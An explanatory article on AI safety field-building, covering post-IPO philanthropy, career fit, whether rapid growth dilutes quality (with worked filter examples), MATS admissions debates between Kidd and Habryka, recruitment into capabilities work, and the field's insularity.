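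Very little of the money has moved. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some will give through donor-advised funds, which let donors set money aside for charity now and choose recipients later, with no deadline for paying it out. Anthropic hasn't announced a timetable for its own fund. The founders have the longest wait, up to a year for some of their shares. The company's stock market filing describes their pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

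AI safety may not get much of the money either. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that nonprofits working on causes from global health to animal welfare also hope for a share. Anthropic's charitable commitments this year include $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area and $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits. The company has also given $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, but Canelakes counts that as policy spending.

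So the share listing had not made people scarcer than money in AI safety by late November, though it could in 2027 or 2028. A field-builder who starts now might have trained people ready by then. Those best placed may be people who can judge projects or run organisations that can absorb large grants. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit connects funders with scientific projects, told reporters that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard", and in 2021 Karnofsky similarly described a shortage of people who could evaluate where money should go.

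### Personal fit

For someone who could do either, the choice depends a lot on their traits. Jake McKinnon, who led Stanford's effective altruism group, told 80,000 Hours: "If you think you'd be good at almost anything, do fieldbuilding." Field-building organisations are mostly small and change direction often, so they suit people who can pick up unfamiliar tasks. It also helps to listen well, enjoy meeting strangers and remember who is looking for what. If it had to choose one trait, 80,000 Hours would choose sincere dedication to AI safety, because newcomers notice it.

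People who could do technical work have an advantage in field-building, since other technical people find them easier to talk to. They also give up the most money, because the median technical job pays more than the median field-building job. However, many field-building organisations match what the private sector pays for similar roles.

People differ on what field-building feels like. Trevor Levin, who makes AI policy grants at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that it often involves more social contact and shorter feedback loops than other work. Karnofsky remembered community building as work where nobody could tell what had succeeded. They may be describing different kinds of feedback. An organiser can find out within a week whether participants liked a workshop, but may never learn whether it changed anyone's career. That uncertainty is a serious consideration for anyone who would be bothered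 by it.

Getting started in field-building is less straightforward than in research or policy, where people can take classes and apply for well-known fellowships. Few programmes train field-builders. 80,000 Hours mostly suggests applying for advertised jobs, and in spring 2026 it recommended the Generator Residency, which helps generalists launch a new project within three months.

It also says that moving from direct work into field-building is generally easier than the reverse. For someone torn between the two, this favours taking the direct job first, unless a particularly good field-building position is open now. Short timelines make recruiting less valuable, especially if it is delayed, so the move into field-building shouldn't wait ten years.

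A commenter on Bergal's article thought that the fear of not getting back into direct work was keeping good people out of field-building, and that this fear was mostly mistaken for able people already in the field. The commenter proposed that funders insure these people by paying a monthly stipend for up to five years if their project fails and they can't find another decent job. If the commenter is right about the fear, funders would rarely pay for long. Even without such insurance, a researcher can mentor a fellow or help run a workshop while keeping their job, which Greenblatt wants more researchers to do.

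## Does rapid growth lower the field's quality?

People who worry about fast growth often call the danger "dilution", a word they use for three different problems. The average newcomer may be less skilled than the people already in the field. Newcomers may be skilled but care less about catastrophic risk, or understand it less well. Or programmes may get worse at telling strong applicants from weak ones as applications increase. One of these problems can occur without the others. For example, an influx of excellent engineers who had never thought about why AI might be dangerous would raise the field's average skill but weaken its sense of purpose.

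Worry about quality has already slowed the field's growth. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd of MATS writes that an influential 2022 memo argued against "mass movement building" because it would dilute the field, and that funders have sometimes deliberately held back young organisations. Kidd's *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023) lists critics' claims that programmes like his trained more aspiring researchers than there were jobs, sent talent into capabilities work, and brought in people who were naive or deferred too much to their mentors. Kidd called these "real and important concerns", but by November 2025 he wrote that he didn't "really understand this concern" about dilution.

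### Average quality and total work

Kidd now expects growth to do more good overall even if it lowers the average quality of researchers. This is mathematically possible. If 100 people each do 10 units of useful work a year, and 200 newcomers arrive who each do 4, the average falls from 10 to 6, but the total rises from 1,000 to 1,800.

Newcomers also take up other people's time. If the original 100 lose half their output to teaching them and checking their work, the total is 1,300, which is still more than before the field grew. If the newcomers also do only 2 units each, the total is 900, and the field would have produced more by staying small.

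*Parallelizing AI alignment research* (Kidd, 2023) gives another reason to grow. Existing teams may run out of time if powerful AI arrives soon, so Kidd wanted more people pursuing approaches that would fail for different reasons. On this view, a single success could matter more than the average quality of the attempts. A commenter on his 2025 article also thought that a few people produce most of the value in safety research, but drew the opposite conclusion, suspecting that the best people are attracted to a field much more by its density of talent than by its size.

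The same commenter brought up "Eternal September", the period in the 1990s when newcomers began joining Usenet discussion boards all year round, faster than older users could teach them the customs. How serious this problem is depends on the growth rate. Kidd talks of making the field 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, which would take steady growth of about 33% to 78% a year. If nobody left, 25% of the field would be in its first year at the lower rate and 44% at the higher one. That leaves three experienced colleagues to teach each newcomer at the lower rate, and little more than one at the higher.

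### Can later filters hold the standard?

Kidd's main answer to dilution is selection. If outreach attracts weak applicants, he says, research funders and later-stage programmes like MATS can keep their standards high. Forums can moderate more strictly, and as a last resort funders can slow the field's growth.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, replied, "No, you can't." Habryka is also the critic who wanted founders to show strategic judgement before starting organisations. He argued that people the filters reject will feel that the field owes them money and jobs, and will turn against whoever runs the filters. He expects some to learn to look like successful applicants and others to press for lower standards, as he thinks has happened with admissions and grades at elite universities.

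A filter can let through a larger share of weak applicants even if nobody games it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme's test passes 80% of strong applicants and 10% of weak ones. If 200 of its 1,000 applicants are strong, 160 strong and 80 weak applicants pass. If a publicity campaign then brings in 3,000 more applicants, all of them weak, the number of weak applicants who pass rises to 380, and the strong share of those who pass falls from two-thirds to about 30%.

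| Situation | Strong applicants who pass | Weak applicants who pass | Strong share of those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 applicants, 20% strong | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 4,000 applicants, 5% strong | 160 | 380 | 30% |
| 4,000 applicants, and weak ones learn to pass 30% of the time | 160 | 1,140 | 12% |
| 4,000 applicants, stricter test (passes 50% of strong, 1% of weak) | 100 | 38 | 72% |
| 4,000 applicants, original test followed by an equally good second one | 128 | 38 | 77% |

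The share falls from 67% to 30% even though the test is as good as before and nobody is gaming it. Once weak applicants learn which credentials and answers score well, the share falls to 12%.

Habryka's *Paranoia* (2025) explains how this could get worse, using economists' example of a used-car market. Buyers who can't spot defective cars offer less for every car, so owners of good cars stop selling, until only the defective ones are left. Inspections solve the problem unless the people selling bad cars also run the inspection business. The equivalent in AI safety would be weak entrants who later review applications and write references.

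A stricter test restores the share of strong people among those admitted, but it rejects 60 more strong applicants than the original test did. Reading the 3,000 additional applications also takes 1,500 hours, at half an hour each. The commenter who raised Eternal September made both points and added that weak newcomers in local groups could hold back their peers before any later screening.

The last row is the most favorable to Kidd. A second test raises the strong share to 77% and loses only 32 strong applicants. But this assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. If MATS and a funder both look at the same papers and coding scores, an applicant who fooled one will probably fool the other.

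Kidd replied that MATS had raised its bar with every programme for four years and that he hadn't felt much pressure from rejected applicants, though he said he might be naive. Another field-builder pointed out that investment banks and trading firms seem to do fine even though they also attract many people who game their hiring. The same person conceded that AI safety gets poorer feedback about who is good.

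### What happened at MATS

MATS admitted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. Among those who completed every stage of the 2025 application, it admitted about 7%. Kidd said that mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on a programming test had risen consistently, though he had no charts ready.

The admission rate is very weak evidence of quality. If the imaginary programme has 240 places both before and after its publicity campaign, and fills them at random from those who pass, its admission rate falls from 24% to 6%. It looks four times as selective, but the number of strong participants drops from 160 to about 71. MATS may have done much better than this, since its number of strong applicants may have grown along with the rest. Habryka noted that his own theory also predicted a falling admission rate, so we can't use the figure to decide between his view and Kidd's.

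Habryka thought it "very very obvious" that the median participant had got worse over the last few cohorts, mainly in understanding. He said that by the end of a programme, half the participants couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd said that, in his experience, this was incorrect. But he agreed that participants probably spend more time on experiments and less on strategy than they did three years earlier, which he thinks is good. MATS had tried strategy workshops and reading groups many times, and few people engaged with them.

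Habryka suspected that ratings had gone up because MATS had added mentors who mostly want machine learning skill. Kidd called this reading "basically correct" and considered the change a feature of the programme. Their dispute is therefore mainly about whether greater technical skill makes up for weaker strategic understanding. Habryka asked whether MATS could break the ratings down by mentor, which would show whether the same mentors were getting better participants.

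The most direct comparison comes from a participant in both the fourth and eighth cohorts, who guessed that quality had gone down slightly. More people impressed them in the fourth cohort, but it also had more "very incompetent people". In the eighth, most people were very concerned about existential risk, though some seemed never to have thought about it. This supports a weaker version of Habryka's complaint, but it rests on one person's memory.

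Another commenter offered an explanation that doesn't involve gaming. The first cohorts drew on people who had been interested in AI safety for years, which left fewer of them for later cohorts, and a better test wouldn't change that.

A MATS mentor questioned whether concern about existential risk is the right thing to look for in technical researchers. The mentor would rather find people who want to understand deeply how intelligence works, but saw few of them at a recent poster session, where a large majority of the projects looked "shallow". As the mentor acknowledged, three months is a short time for deep work. Participants' careers also benefit most from projects with visible results, and better applicants would face the same pressures. The mentor didn't compare these posters with earlier ones, so the remark isn't evidence of a decline.

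The choice of mentors can also pull a programme away from its purpose. One critic said that people field-builders recruit for a hard problem often switch to an easier, useless one, and accused MATS of dropping the mentors who worked on the real problems. Kidd replied that the accusation referred to two mentors, and that MATS had made a tough decision with advice from a committee of experts. The critic later called MATS the best-run organisation they had encountered, but didn't accept deferring to a committee as an excuse.

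### Harm from badly done field-building

Asya Bergal says field-building can also misrepresent important ideas to broad audiences, alienate people who would have been sympathetic, and give influence to people who make the field worse. She counts the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder and effective altruist donor convicted of fraud, among the substantial negatives. Her best guess is that the benefits have been much larger, and she expects most projects by "thoughtful, high-context individuals" to do a lot of good. Fast growth makes it harder to find such people for each project, because experienced people have to be spread over more projects.

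80,000 Hours adds that the most capable people may be the easiest to put off, since they often have high standards and good alternatives. It still thinks harm is much rarer than benefit, because field-building mostly just prompts people to think harder about their careers, people tend to notice when advice doesn't suit them, and few give up on AI safety after one bad impression. But newcomers are the least able to recognise bad advice, and 80,000 Hours admits that people who don't get involved are hard to survey.

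A commenter on Bergal's article reported meeting dozens of people who seemed pressured to work on AI regardless of their background. Someone replied that Kairos words its decision emails to nudge some applicants towards other options without discouraging those who would read too much into a rejection.

The most serious criticism of field-building is that it supplies talent to companies that speed up AI. A commenter on Kidd's article had helped with recruiting workshops for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI risk organisation, between 2018 and 2020. The participant they most obviously influenced had little interest in AI safety before deciding to work on it, and a few months later left their job to do capabilities work at OpenAI. The commenter still guessed that the workshops did more good than harm, but warned that recruiters know little about the people they influence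 and have almost no control over what those people do next.

Kidd estimated that only about 2% of MATS alumni do capabilities work at leading AI companies. MATS later reported eight alumni in safety for every one in capabilities, which implies that about 10% work in capabilities if 80% work in safety. That figure may be higher because it includes capabilities work elsewhere. In 2023, Kidd thought one additional typical MATS participant in safety was worth 5 to 10 additional typical capabilities researchers. By March 2026, someone from MATS put the figure closer to 100.

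Nobody has measured any of this, but MATS could do net good even with less favourable numbers. With eight safety researchers for every capabilities researcher, it does net harm only if a capabilities researcher does more than eight times as much harm as a safety researcher does good.

Critics can reject the way MATS sorts its alumni, though. About 22% do safety work at for-profit companies, and Habryka thinks safety researchers at the leading AI companies have come under pressure to understate the risks. Counting all of that 22% as harmful would leave 58% of alumni helping and about 32% doing harm, a ratio of less than two to one.

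Bergal expects future programmes to speed up AI much less than earlier ones may have done, because so much interest and money now comes from people with no connection to AI safety.

### The risks of a closed field

Keeping the field small and familiar also has drawbacks. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a community centred on London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where researchers, funders and company staff often work with, live with and date one another. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of that community, is also Transformer's main funder.

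Many of these researchers publish on LessWrong or post papers online before any peer review, and they have good reasons. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers a very long time in AI. Overworked academics also increasingly hand their reviewing to ChatGPT. But even imperfect outside review can catch things that insiders miss. Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, ignore mainstream academic venues and reinvent existing methods. Another group has compared studies of "scheming" AI with ape-language research from 50 years ago, warning that a small set of like-minded authors may read too much into their results. *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made* likewise attributes lower-quality work to limited contact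 with academia and a lack of peer review.

A field can grow quickly and remain insular, since the complaint about reinvented methods concerns a recent influx of trainees. In 2023 MATS advertised mainly through AI safety and effective altruism channels, partly because it wanted applicants who cared about catastrophic risk. Recruiting this way helps keep the field committed to its purpose, but it also fills the field with people who already agree with one another.

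*The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in Transformer, argues on political grounds that a broader base may be the only way for the field to achieve its goals. Members of the public can support AI safety without passing a research programme's test, so a large public movement could exist alongside selective training.

### Proposed safeguards

MATS had several safeguards in 2023. It paid much less than a typical participant could earn from an industry internship, required background knowledge equivalent to an introductory AI safety course, and asked applicants to engage with difficult questions about the subject. A month into the in-person phase, participants had to submit a plan explaining which threat their project addressed and how it would help. MATS also told them to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn how their mentors think without simply adopting their conclusions.

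These measures may have become less effective. Low pay deters careerists only if the programme doesn't lead to a lucrative job, and Habryka thought in 2025 that highly paid industry roles were attracting most of the applicants. Some participants had seemingly never thought about existential risk, which is odd if MATS still required background knowledge by then.

The person who attended two cohorts proposed testing applicants without internet access on basic questions, such as why a trained AI system might start to seek power. Applicants could study for the test, but they would at least learn the argument by doing so. The same person wanted MATS to state bluntly on its website that AI could kill everyone, to deter people who only want a line on their CV. That might also deter outsiders who would challenge the field's assumptions. Kidd tries to guard against groupthink by choosing some mentors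 for diversity, putting people who disagree on the selection committee, and requiring everyone to declare conflicts of interest.

A commenter on Bergal's article suggested that a programme is good if it sends people to positions that reward helping others understand AI accurately, and bad if it sends them where the incentives favour building more powerful systems.

In *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, Koehler (2025) proposes teaching the habits of thought that effective altruism has tried to encourage, such as taking the scale of a problem seriously, asking whose welfare counts, and being willing to revise one's goals. Koehler, who runs the web programme at 80,000 Hours, argues that nobody has a reliable plan for making AI go well, so people need to be able to change course without waiting for an institution to tell them. Koehler also thinks an explicitly moral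 community helps people resist the money, power and status that AI offers. Koehler considered whether a new movement could do this better, but thought building one would take too long and probably fail. *The soul of EA is in trouble* raises the related concern that programmes that set out to help people do the most good count career changes into AI as success.

One reader of Koehler's memo doubted that teaching the concepts achieves much with people who aren't already inclined to think that way. If that's right, the teaching would mostly be another way of selecting people who are, and drawing heavily on one movement could make the field more insular.

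Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, objected more strongly, calling effective altruism's work on AI safety "a talent program for Anthropic". Elmore thinks the movement's support for Anthropic isn't open to revision, so recruiting more young people into the movement wouldn't teach them to make flexible decisions. Ben West replied that effective altruists made up more than 80% of the people on the least glamorous safety projects West had worked on, but usually seemed to be under a quarter of trust and safety teams at leading AI companies. Elmore answered that other work may exist in theory, but in practice jobs at those companies attract people. Nearly three-quarters of MATS alumni who work in AI safety do so outside for-profit companies, though the companies may still be getting a disproportionate share of the most capable.
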